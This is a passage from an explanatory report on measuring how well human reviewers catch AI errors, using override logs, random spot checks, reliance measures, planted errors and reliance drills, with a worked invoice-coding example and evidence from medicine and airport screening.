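All 500 of the additional missed errors are among the accepted outputs, so a study of overrides would not find them. A lender can eventually discover some of its missed errors, because each loan it makes will be repaid or not, but an invoice in the wrong account may stay there permanently.

#### What the rules now require

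The best-known US supervisory guidance on overrides, issued jointly by the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve (as SR 11-7), is no longer in force. It told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and to track and analyse how the overrides performed. It said that a high override rate was often a sign that the model needed revision, as was an override process that consistently improved on the model. The second sign is useful because reviewers who consistently improve on a model must know something that the model doesn't use.

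In April 2026 the agencies replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, has no passage on overrides. The closest it has is a statement that a model which no longer performs as expected may warrant "overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment", an overlay being a correction that the bank applies to the model's output. The guidance sets no enforceable standards. It also excludes generative and agentic AI and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for both. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of the same date, also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring and said that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

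The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) is much stricter. Its *Input and Output Overrides* requires banks to limit how often and how far staff override models. If staff frequently and materially override a model, the bank must treat it as unfit for purpose and recalibrate or replace it. Staff also must not ignore the output of an approved model, even when that output is commercially disappointing.

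If the accounts department followed the rule on frequent overrides, it could judge a good system to be faulty. After a scare like the embarrassing payment in the first section, reviewers would override more than 2,000 invoices a month, even though the system was still right 95% of the time. The UAE rule does require the bank to analyse whether weaknesses in the model caused the overrides, and that analysis ought to show that they didn't. But any hard limit also gives staff who are close to it a reason to accept outputs they doubt. The rule makes more sense in lending, where a loan officer may want to approve a customer to win business and the model is partly there to prevent that.

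### Errors that reviewers let stand

People challenge some errors more readily than others. The 2011 guidance observed that users of a bank's models are less likely to question outcomes that benefit them. Similarly, a budget holder will quickly dispute a charge that belongs to somebody else but may be slower to ask why a large bill never arrived.

The direction of an error can also matter when the person checking has nothing to gain. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise, telling some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw a harsh mark, on work that deserved 8, and others saw a lenient one, on work that deserved 2. Before entering their own mark, all the teachers saw a list of which of the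 student's five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark.

Teachers who thought the harsh mark came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. In a regression, the estimated effect of the label was 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. With the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference.

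The student's work and the error were the same under both labels, so a log of the teachers' corrections would have differed only because of what they believed about the source. The chest X-ray experiment in the previous section found no significant effect of an AI label on physicians' accuracy, but its results did not separate errors by direction in this way. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the algorithm as able and responsible. That is a little puzzling, because teachers on average rated the algorithm less favourably than they rated a colleague. The finding that teachers changed the algorithm's harsh marks less than a colleague's is firmer than this explanation, but it comes from one hypothetical case per teacher, with no real student who could contest the mark.

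A simple count of overrides would have missed part of the problem. A teacher who raised the harsh mark from 5 to 6 would be logged as having intervened, although the mark was still two points too low. For outputs on a scale, such as marks, prices or risk scores, the size of an edit is more informative than whether one was made. Counting overrides that raise the system's figure separately from those that lower it is also useful. If the department changes how the screen describes the system, say from "suggested account" to "AI-suggested account", it should note the date, because overrides may change even if the system's reliability does not.

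### Review time and opened evidence

Many review tools can record how long an output stays on screen. Suppose a reviewer's typical time per invoice falls from 40 seconds to 15 over six months. The reviewer may have stopped reading, or may have learned to recognise 200 regular suppliers at a glance. Long times are also hard to interpret, because the timer keeps running while the reviewer answers the telephone.

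Less effort can also be a reasonable response to the system. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in an online fact-checking experiment that people reduced their effort when the AI made a confident prediction. This saves time for the doubtful cases if confident predictions are more often right, but it is complacency if they aren't. Measuring how long people spend on each case doesn't distinguish the two. The participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, so reduced effort on a case doesn't mean that a person is relying on the AI too much.

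Differences in review time between simple and complex items are more useful than the average review time. A monthly telephone bill should take less time than a three-page construction invoice with items for four budgets. If a reviewer who used to spend a minute longer on construction invoices now accepts both in 15 seconds, a manager has a reason to check some of those invoices for missed errors, which the review times alone can't prove.

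A record of which documents the reviewer opened can establish slightly more. If the screen shows only the supplier, the total and the proposed account, someone who accepts without opening the scanned invoice cannot have compared the account with the items on it. A high share of unopened invoices is then good evidence that checking has become superficial. A low share doesn't show that checking is thorough, since a person can open a scan without reading it. Reviewers who learn that managers count opened scans may also start opening and immediately closing every one, which would make the figure worthless.

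### Work that never reaches the log

Every measure so far depends on the reviewer looking at an output and making a decision about it. But people who have given up on a system may stop using it, as when a doctor leaves an AI device in a drawer, and then there are no overrides or other decisions to record.

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* is the protocol for a trial of AI-enabled stethoscopes in up to 200 general practices in North West London and North Wales. The trial randomly assigns practices either to continue usual care or to receive stethoscopes that can detect signs of three heart conditions. Clinicians use the stethoscopes at their own discretion. One main outcome is the rate at which heart failure appears in patients' records. The other compares how many of those diagnoses come through hospital admission with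 how many come through community routes.

This design tests the effect of making the device available, which is what a health service needs to know. But if diagnoses failed to rise, researchers could not tell from the outcome alone whether the device was inaccurate or clinicians rarely used it. An override rate would not help, because it would cover only the examinations in which clinicians chose to use the device. The researchers also planned to survey the clinicians, who could be asked about the patients they examined without it.

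Reliance can look healthier when reviewers stop using the system for some of their work. Suppose reviewers in the accounts department tire of the system's poor suggestions for building contractors and start coding those 1,000 invoices by hand, without looking at what it proposes. They used to override 150 of those suggestions. The log now contains 9,000 invoices and 245 overrides, so the override rate falls from 3.95% to 2.7%. A manager might conclude that reviewers had come to accept the system, when they had actually stopped using it for a tenth of the invoices.

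Users also remove decisions from the log when they turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. The 97% approval rate therefore excludes commands that users had decided in advance not to review.

A team can guard against both by counting all the items that arrived, not just those that were reviewed. The department knows from its ledger that 10,000 invoices arrived. If reviewers decided on only 9,000 of the system's proposals, it can ask what happened to the other 1,000. Staff may have coded them without using the AI, or the AI may have coded them without any review.

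## Spot checks of accepted and rejected outputs

In the drifted month, the accounts department's reviewers overrode 390 invoices and accepted 9,610, of which 700 were in the wrong account. A spot check, an independent second review of a random sample of outputs, can reveal errors like these if the sample includes accepted outputs as well as overridden ones.

### Drawing and judging the sample

The department splits the month's invoices into two lists, accepted and overridden, and a computer draws at random from each. The draw is random because a supervisor choosing by eye would pick the odd-looking invoices, and taking the first 300 would miss anything that changed later in the month. Any invoices that went through without review need a separate list.

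A second person, the checker, then codes each sampled invoice from the original document. The checker should not see the first reviewer's decision, and preferably not the system's suggestion either. In several of the experiments described earlier, wrong suggestions led physicians away from correct answers, and seeing "office supplies, accepted" beside an invoice could mislead a checker in the same way. Shuffling the two lists together stops the checker from guessing which invoices the first reviewer rejected.

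If the checker chooses the same account as the system, the team counts the system's proposal as correct. If they differ, a third person applies the department's coding rules to decide whether the proposal was correct. This step is worthwhile because checkers make mistakes too. Suppose 6 of 300 accepted invoices are wrong, and the checker miscodes 2% of the other 294. Without a third person, the team would count about 12 errors, twice the true number.

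For overridden invoices, the team should also compare the reviewer's replacement with the settled answer, to see how often reviewers who caught an error then corrected it.

### Checking only the overrides

Checking only the overrides would overstate the catch rate, even though there are just 390 of them and each one marks a disagreement. The team would find that 300 were justified. Reviewers had caught all 300 of those errors, so the catch rate would appear to be 100%, when the true rate is 30%. Adding complaints would barely help. If budget holders reported 20 wrong accounts among the accepted invoices, the apparent catch rate would still be 300 out of 320, or 94%.

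Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs when a test's result affects which patients get the definitive examination that would show whether the test was right. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

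An override of an AI output is like a positive medical test, and the catch rate is like the test's sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the people who test positive makes sensitivity look too high and specificity, the share of healthy people the test clears, look too low. The accounts team would see both distortions if it checked only overrides. The only correct outputs in its sample would be the 90 that reviewers needlessly overrode, so the false-override rate would also appear to be 100%, when it is really 1%.

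Researchers have often made this mistake. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

A milder form of the bias comes from using a weaker standard for one group than for the other. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. An accounts team does much the same if it checks overridden invoices against the coding rules but treats accepted ones as correct unless somebody complains.

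When Facebook began reporting figures on hate speech, its software had found 23.6% of the posts it removed before any user reported them (Facebook, 2021). That share later passed 97%, but it covers only posts that the company caught. Facebook acknowledged that the figure did not show what the company was missing, and it preferred to judge progress by prevalence, the share of all views that are of violating content. Its parent company, Meta, estimates prevalence by having staff label a sample of views, whether or not anyone has reported the posts.

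### Working out the drifted month

Suppose the department checks all 390 overrides and a random 300 of the 9,610 accepted invoices. It finds that 300 of the overrides were justified and that 22 of the sampled invoices are in the wrong account.

Those 22 are 7.3% of the sample, which implies about 705 missed errors among the 9,610. This estimate assumes that the unchecked invoices resemble the checked ones, so the sample must be random. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the same step in medicine, called the Begg and Greenes method. Statisticians take the proportion of patients with the disease among those who had the definitive test and apply it to those who did not.

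Another sample of 300 would probably contain slightly more or fewer errors. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty. If the team drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 22 errors in 300, the interval runs from about 4.9% to 10.9%, or from 470 to 1,043 missed errors.

Reviewers caught 300 of the system's 1,005 errors (300 + 705) and overrode 90 of the 8,995 invoices that the system got right.

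| | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-error rate | 705 / 10,000 | 7.0% | 4.7% to 10.4% | 7.0% |
| Catch rate (c) | 300 / 1,005 | 30% | 22% to 39% | 30% |
| Reliability (r) | 8,995 / 10,000 | 90% | 87% to 92% | 90% |
| False-override rate (f) | 90 / 8,995 | 1.0% | 1.0% to 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the baseline month, before the drift, about 6 of 300 accepted invoices would have been wrong, with an interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. This interval does not overlap with the one for the drifted month, although the override rate changed by only 0.05 percentage points between the two months.

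The estimates are less dependable when the sample contains very few errors. If the 300 accepted invoices had included just one error, the team would have estimated 32 missed errors and a catch rate of 90%. A second error would have doubled the estimate of missed errors and lowered the estimated catch rate to 82%. In the simulations in the paper on the PSA test, the standard corrections were inadequate when there were few missed cases. A team in this position should report the interval for the catch rate, which runs from 63% to 98% for one error in 300.

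### How many outputs to check

Accepted outputs can contain errors even when a random sample of them has none. If a share p of accepted outputs is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n checks without an error, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 checks without an error, up to 1% of accepted invoices could still be wrong, or 96 of the 9,610. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 checks without an error.

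A monthly spot check is also a poor way to compare individual reviewers. With ten reviewers, a sample of 300 contains about 30 invoices from each. By the same rule, a reviewer with 30 clean checks could still be missing errors on 10% of the invoices they accept. Pooling several months helps, as long as neither the system nor the work has changed.

When a sample does contain errors, the width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of checks. At an error rate of 7%, 300 checks give a margin of about three percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes 1,200 checks. The total number of accepted invoices hardly affects precision, so a department that accepted 96,100 would get nearly the same margin from 300 checks as one that accepted 9,610.

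Some errors cost more than others. Suppose 200 of the accepted invoices are for very large sums. A plain random sample of 300 would include about six of them, too few to learn much about them. The team can instead stratify, dividing the invoices into groups by risk or type of task and drawing a separate random sample from each. It might check 100 of the 200 large invoices and 200 of the other 9,410.

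The team then has to weight the results, because it deliberately checked a larger share of the large invoices. Suppose it finds 15 errors among the large ones and 14 among the others. Each large invoice in the sample stands for two in the pile, and each of the others stands for about 47, so the team estimates 15 × 2 + 14 × 47.05 = 689 missed errors, or 7.2%. Without weighting, the 29 errors in 300 invoices would give a rate of 9.7%, or 929 missed errors. The team also learns that 15% of its large invoices are wrong, which it couldn't tell from the overall rate.

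Meta samples in this way for some kinds of violation, taking more views from contexts where a violation is more likely. Regulators may also come to depend on such methods. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) considers how a platform could report recall, the share of all violations that it catches, which is equivalent to the catch rate. It proposes stratified sampling because estimating recall from a plain random sample could be a disproportionate burden. In a case study of Reddit, it also finds that the Act's wording allows several ways of calculating the figure. An accounts team should likewise write down what it counts as an error, and in which group of invoices, before it starts.

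### Comparing judgements before and after advice

A low catch rate has at least two possible causes. Reviewers may know the right answer but defer to the system, or they may not know it and would have made the same mistake alone. Spot checks can't distinguish between these causes because they record only the final decision.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that can. Each person answers first without help, then sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The measures use only the cases where exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at the start:

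relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to follow correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always chose well between their own answer and the AI's would score 1 on each.

Suppose a clerk codes 100 invoices this way. On 76 of them the clerk and the system are both right, and on 4 they choose the same wrong account. On 12 the clerk is wrong and the system is right, and the clerk switches to the system's answer on 9, for a relative AI reliance of 9/12, or 75%. On the last 8 the clerk is right and the system is wrong, and the clerk keeps the original answer on 4, for a relative self-reliance of 4/8, or 50%. If the clerk also keeps every answer that matched the system's, 89 final answers are correct, compared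 with 84 for the clerk alone and 88 for the system alone.

The clerk caught 4 of the 12 errors the system made here (33%). On 4 of the 8 missed errors, the clerk had the right answer but gave it up, and on the other 4 the clerk never had it. Better training in the coding rules might help when the clerk doesn't have the right answer, but would do little when the clerk has it and gives it up.

The measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just held the same view, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* restricts its definition of reliance to disagreements for a similar reason. So high agreement can mean very little. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed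 over 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners and found agreement with the AI as high as 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied considerably between tasks.

The two measures need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right exactly half the time. Without explanations, participants had a relative self-reliance of 71.9% and a relative AI reliance of 29.6%. The second figure means that they kept 70.4% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, so they stuck to their first answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. That looks more like stubbornness than an ability to recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the first figure. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants kept 69.5% of right answers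 and 61.1% of wrong ones, so they discriminated a little better, though the improvement was at the edge of statistical significance.

The April 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis covers 22 studies, of which ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. The catch rate and the false-override rate belong to an older approach based only on the final decision, which the review calls the traditional view.

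To use the newer measures, a working team would have to do every task twice, know the right answers and collect a large number of disagreements. In the clerk's case only 8 invoices in 100 counted towards relative self-reliance, so collecting 100 such cases would take 1,250 invoices coded twice. Asking for a first answer may also change how people use the advice, so the results may not describe the ordinary routine. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people distinguish three diseases with an AI's help, and observed that repeated contact with the AI could affect even the first answers people gave before seeing its advice on a case. A department could still run the exercise on a few hundred invoices once or twice a year to find out why its catch rate is low.

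### Fallible checkers and uncertain answers

Spot checks depend on the checker being right more often than the people whose work they check. That is doubtful when they have all had the same training, read the same manual and trust the same system. Any error in the sample of accepted invoices has already got past one reviewer, so it is probably harder than average to spot. If the checker missed half of the 22 errors, the team would find 11, estimate 352 missed errors instead of 705, and put the catch rate at 46% instead of 30%. The third person would not notice, because the checker and the system would agree on those invoices. Medical researchers have the same problem when the definitive test is imperfect, which *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* lists as a general source of bias.

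Checkers are probably weakest on hard cases. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave students and staff at a German campus four mathematical problems and let them use ChatGPT. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest, participants' belief that their solutions were correct exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points, though they were less confident that they could prove it. The study had only 21 to 36 participants at a time and none was a professional checker, so it is weak evidence about an accounts office.

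A department can reduce shared blind spots by choosing a checker from outside the team, such as someone who manages one of the budgets. The third person can also re-examine a small random sample of the invoices on which the checker and the system agreed. The team can test both checkers and reviewers with planted errors, whose answers it knows in advance.

Reviewers can't always establish the right answer in time. An invoice for a laptop may belong to one of two projects, for example, and the managers may not have decided which. If 22 of the 300 accepted invoices are wrong and another 15 can't yet be judged, the team can calculate two error rates: 7.3% if the 15 are counted as correct and 12.3% if they are counted as wrong. Dropping the 15 would give 7.7%, but that assumes they are wrong no more often than the rest. The team should keep the sampled cases so that it can revise the estimate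 when the year-end audit settles some of the 15.

Written work is harder to spot-check because, as Raees and Papangelis note, the outputs of generative AI often have no fixed right answer. A checker can't simply mark a contract summary as correct, but can check whether it leaves out a payment deadline. Teams that review such outputs need to agree on a short list of faults like this, and the error rate they measure will depend on the list.

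Finally, at three minutes each, the 690 checks in the example take more than 34 hours a month. The department could save over 14 of those hours by checking a random 100 of the overrides instead of all 390. If 77 of the 100 were justified, uncertainty about the other 290 would move the estimated catch rate only between 27% and 32%. The sample of accepted invoices already leaves it uncertain between 22% and 39%, so extra hours are better spent checking more accepted invoices.

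### Published scores and AI checkers

A vendor's test results may not replace spot checks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high score on a public benchmark may establish little about a model's reliability, even on tasks much simpler than coding invoices. If the model behind a manager's system scores 97%, the system may not be 97% reliable.

Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

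The 86% figure understates the models' reliability, since it counts a single slip in 16 as a failure. If a model was right on 97% of tries and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because many of the errors are concentrated on particular questions, which a model gets wrong repeatedly. An accounts system with this tendency might be nearly perfect on most suppliers and wrong every month on one, and nobody could tell which one from an average score.

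Reliability also depends on the type of input and the model's settings. The nine highest-ranked models passed the 16-answer test on 83% to 97% of text-only groups but only 64% to 89% of those with images, and many invoices arrive as scans. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 80.5% to 63.1% overall when the researchers set it to do less reasoning before it answered. A vendor that runs a model on a cheaper setting than the one in the published test may be selling a noticeably less reliable product. The benchmark is also a poor guide to invoices because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

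*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, argues that organisations also have to measure AI systems after release, because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. It describes best practice for this monitoring as still at an early stage and lists the right balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the open questions.

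Using a second AI as the checker would make it affordable to check every invoice, but different models can fail on the same questions. In one of Kelly and colleagues' groups of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three companies, failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. People tend to fail on different questions than models do. They did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects and read text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. People also make mistakes on easy material, and individual raters got 90.8% of the benchmark's original questions right.

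An AI checker may be most useful for choosing which outputs people should check. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes this approach in content moderation, where a model's scores make suspicious items more likely to be sampled and weighting then corrects for their overrepresentation. Suppose a second AI flags 1,000 of the 9,610 accepted invoices, and 500 of the 700 missed errors are among them. Checking 150 flagged and 150 unflagged invoices, instead of 300 chosen at random, reduces the margin of error on the number of missed errors from about 280 either way to about 220. If the AI's flags are worthless, the estimate becomes less precise, but weighting still keeps it unbiased as long as every invoice had some chance of selection.

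## Planted errors that test whether reviewers still catch mistakes

Spot checks reveal little about the catch rate when a system makes few errors, because a sample of 300 accepted invoices may contain no errors. The department would then know that few errors were getting through, but not whether its reviewers would catch errors if the system made more of them.

A planted error is a known mistake that the team puts into the review stream. Someone works out the right account for an invoice, and the screen shows the reviewer a wrong one as if the system had proposed it. The share of these proposals that reviewers override directly measures their catch rate, so the team doesn't have to wait for the system to fail. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. At three minutes per invoice, preparing the 100 takes five hours. In *Maintaining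 Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) propose planting errors in this way where natural ones are too rare, and they compare the method to planting faults in software.

Planted errors can also help a team estimate how many errors the system makes. In the drifted month, a check of the overrides showed that reviewers had caught 300 real errors. If they caught 30 of 100 planted errors, the 300 were probably about 30% of the system's errors, which implies that it made 1,000 and reviewers missed 700. The interval for the total runs from about 760 to 1,370 errors, close to what the team got by spot-checking 300 accepted invoices. But the estimate is reliable only if planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If the planted errors were easier and reviewers caught 60 of them, the team would estimate that the system made 500 errors and reviewers missed only 200.

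### The reliance drill

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planted errors as a standard workplace test for people who use AI. It calls people over-reliant if they try to follow AI advice "for a problem that they would solve more effectively on their own". This definition doesn't cover every case of accepting an output that should be rejected. For example, a clerk who doesn't know that van repairs belong under maintenance will miss an error about van repairs, but would have made the same mistake alone. Planting obscure errors therefore mostly tests whether clerks know the rules for coding expenses, and a drill detects over-reliance in this sense only if the person could have avoided the planted error when working alone.

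The closest existing practice is the phishing simulation, in which a company sends its own employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them. Large companies often run these themselves and smaller ones hire specialists. Hunter and colleagues expect that reliance drills could work the same way, though they accept that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that an employee who deletes every slightly odd email usually loses little, whereas a reviewer who rejects every slightly odd output undoes a lot of correct work. *Human review*, audit guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an option for ensuring that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

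The error planted in a drill must be serious enough to matter but should not be too obvious. If any mistake would make the output useless, a small one will do. If speed also matters, the organisation has to decide how inaccurate the AI's quick answer can be before a slower, unaided person would do better. An organisation that can't set this threshold in advance can plant errors of several sizes and see which ones reviewers miss.

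Staff can write the errors by hand or tell the AI to make them. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to give a convincing false answer to a medical exam question about a heart sound. The model attributed the sound to a narrowed valve, when the correct answer was a hole between the heart's upper chambers. Without the instruction, it typically answered the question correctly.

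Next, the organisation assesses the risk. An unannounced drill during ordinary work gives the most accurate picture of how people behave, but an error that nobody stops could do real harm. A hospital manager might schedule drills for times when there is no emergency, or let doctors suspend them. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear command and control and propose using a separate training environment instead. Nuclear power stations in the United States already do something similar. According to Gan and Gan, licensed reactor operators there practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary, and take an annual operating test.

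Hunter and colleagues illustrate the drill with doctors who use an AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important planted medical error. If a doctor tried to send that draft, the email system would block it and flag the doctor as potentially over-reliant on the AI. At that rate, the accounts department would plant ten errors a month, or one for each reviewer.

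After the drill, the organisation checks for harm. If someone accepted the planted error, the organisation has to undo its effects. It should also find out whether the drills have damaged morale, made people distrust good output, or driven them to AI tools that nobody monitors. It can use a debriefing to explain the purpose of the drill and what people should learn from it.

The last step is to correct over-reliance, starting with the mildest response. A reviewer who missed a planted error would first be told about it, and one who kept missing them might take a course on techniques such as checklists. If many reviewers miss errors, the organisation should look at how it arranges the work, and in an extreme case might remove the AI.

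Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial but reported no results. At least 150 medical students would answer questions alone, with AI advice, or with AI advice plus one or two drills and feedback. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the drills reduced over-reliance and whether they made students reject good advice. Without results, the case for the drills rests on plausibility and on experience with planted errors in other kinds of work.

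### Threat images at airport checkpoints

Airport security has the most experience with planted errors. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it planted an image. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without that image. The share of planted images that a screener detects is the hit rate, which corresponds to the catch rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners below a minimum hit rate to take extra training and pass a test before they resume work.

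Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 1,199,838 planted images and 728 screeners. The system planted threats in 2.9% of images. The study shows what it takes to get a trustworthy score from planted errors, but it can't show how people defer to AI, because these screeners were searching bags, not reviewing an AI's verdict.

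Statistical reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than from chance, such as who happened to get the easy images. At 0.7, chance accounts for 30% of the variation. Buser and colleagues estimated it by randomly splitting each screener's images into two halves and calculating how closely the hit rates in the two halves agreed across screeners. In periods when the average hit rate was below 90%, a screener needed about 100 planted images for a statistical reliability of 0.7.

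Longer tests give more consistent scores, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has statistical reliability ρ, a test k times as long has

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a test with 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, a test with 171 images is 1.71 times as long and has a calculated reliability of 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. For 386 images, the result is 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.9. The formula closely matched the airport's data. Buser and colleagues cite the usual advice that a reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups or for a first indication, but that a score with consequences for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

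The accounts department could plant 100 errors a month, in 1% of its invoices, so each of its ten reviewers would get ten. The table shows what the airport needed to reach each level and how long one reviewer in the department would take at ten errors a month, assuming the department also needs 100 errors to reach 0.7.

| Statistical reliability | Planted errors per person, by formula | Months at ten a month | Airport average | Airport, last half-year |
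|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 10 | 125 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 171 | 17 | 214 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 386 | 39 | 481 | 728 |

The airport needed more images towards the end because the average hit rate had risen above 90%. Most screeners were then close to the maximum, so their scores differed little. No screener saw 728 planted images in the last half-year. A department whose reviewers are all about equally good would also need far more than 100 planted errors per reviewer to rank them.

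A department of this size should therefore score the group, not individuals. At ten planted errors a month, one reviewer would take more than three years to reach 0.9, and the system would probably have changed by then. At one a month, as in the doctors' example, a reviewer would take over eight years to see even 100 planted errors. The whole group sees 100 in a single month at the faster pace, enough to estimate its catch rate to within about eight percentage points. Monthly scores for individuals would mostly reflect luck. If all ten reviewers had a true catch rate of 80%, about three of them would still miss three or more of their ten planted errors in a typical month.

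A consistent score is useful only if it also predicts how well people detect real threats. At the airport, auditors test this covertly by trying to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' hit rates with the results of nearly 1,200 of these tests (the paper gives both 1,184 and 1,194), in which screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which corresponds to finding about 85% of the items rather than 79%.

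This is good evidence that planted threats measure something real, though it comes from one airport. The hit rates were based on an average of 1,072 planted images per screener, so a hit rate based on only 100 might predict less well. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another. Screeners also did better on planted threats than in covert tests. Planted errors may therefore be better for comparing groups or tracking changes over time than for estimating the share of real errors people catch.

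### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers also show the effect. It occurs partly because people who rarely see a target need stronger evidence before they report one.

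A better AI system could therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. If the accounts system improved from 95% to 99% reliability, its monthly errors would fall from 500 to 100. If reviewers still caught 80% of errors, they would miss 20 a month instead of 100. If their catch rate dropped to 40% because errors had become so rare, they would miss 60.

Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem, because if most of them miss a typical error, a majority vote will usually miss it too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51% of those cells on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

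Planting errors makes errors more common, so it can change how people treat the rest of their work. Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 290 people who labelled cell images on DiagnosUs, a medical crowdsourcing platform. A third of the images had known answers, and participants got feedback on those. Cancerous cells made up either 20% or 50% of the known-answer images, and always 20% of the others. When the known-answer share was 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms. Airports use threat image projection (TIP) partly to make threats less rare and keep screeners alert. But reviewers who see many planted errors come to expect errors, so their measured catch rate may fall when the planting stops.

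Planted errors might only make people more suspicious, without helping them tell right from wrong. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates these two effects. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they report one. Chen and Howe tested both in two small experiments on a possible method for breast screening. In the second, volunteers looked for blurry discs that resembled tumours, and 4% of the images contained one. The researchers then raised that share to 44% by adding images that always contained a target. They told participants about the added images because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

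The volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity was about the same as in a procedure where two people viewed each image. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The comparison was demanding, however, because only one person made the initial search of each image in the new method.

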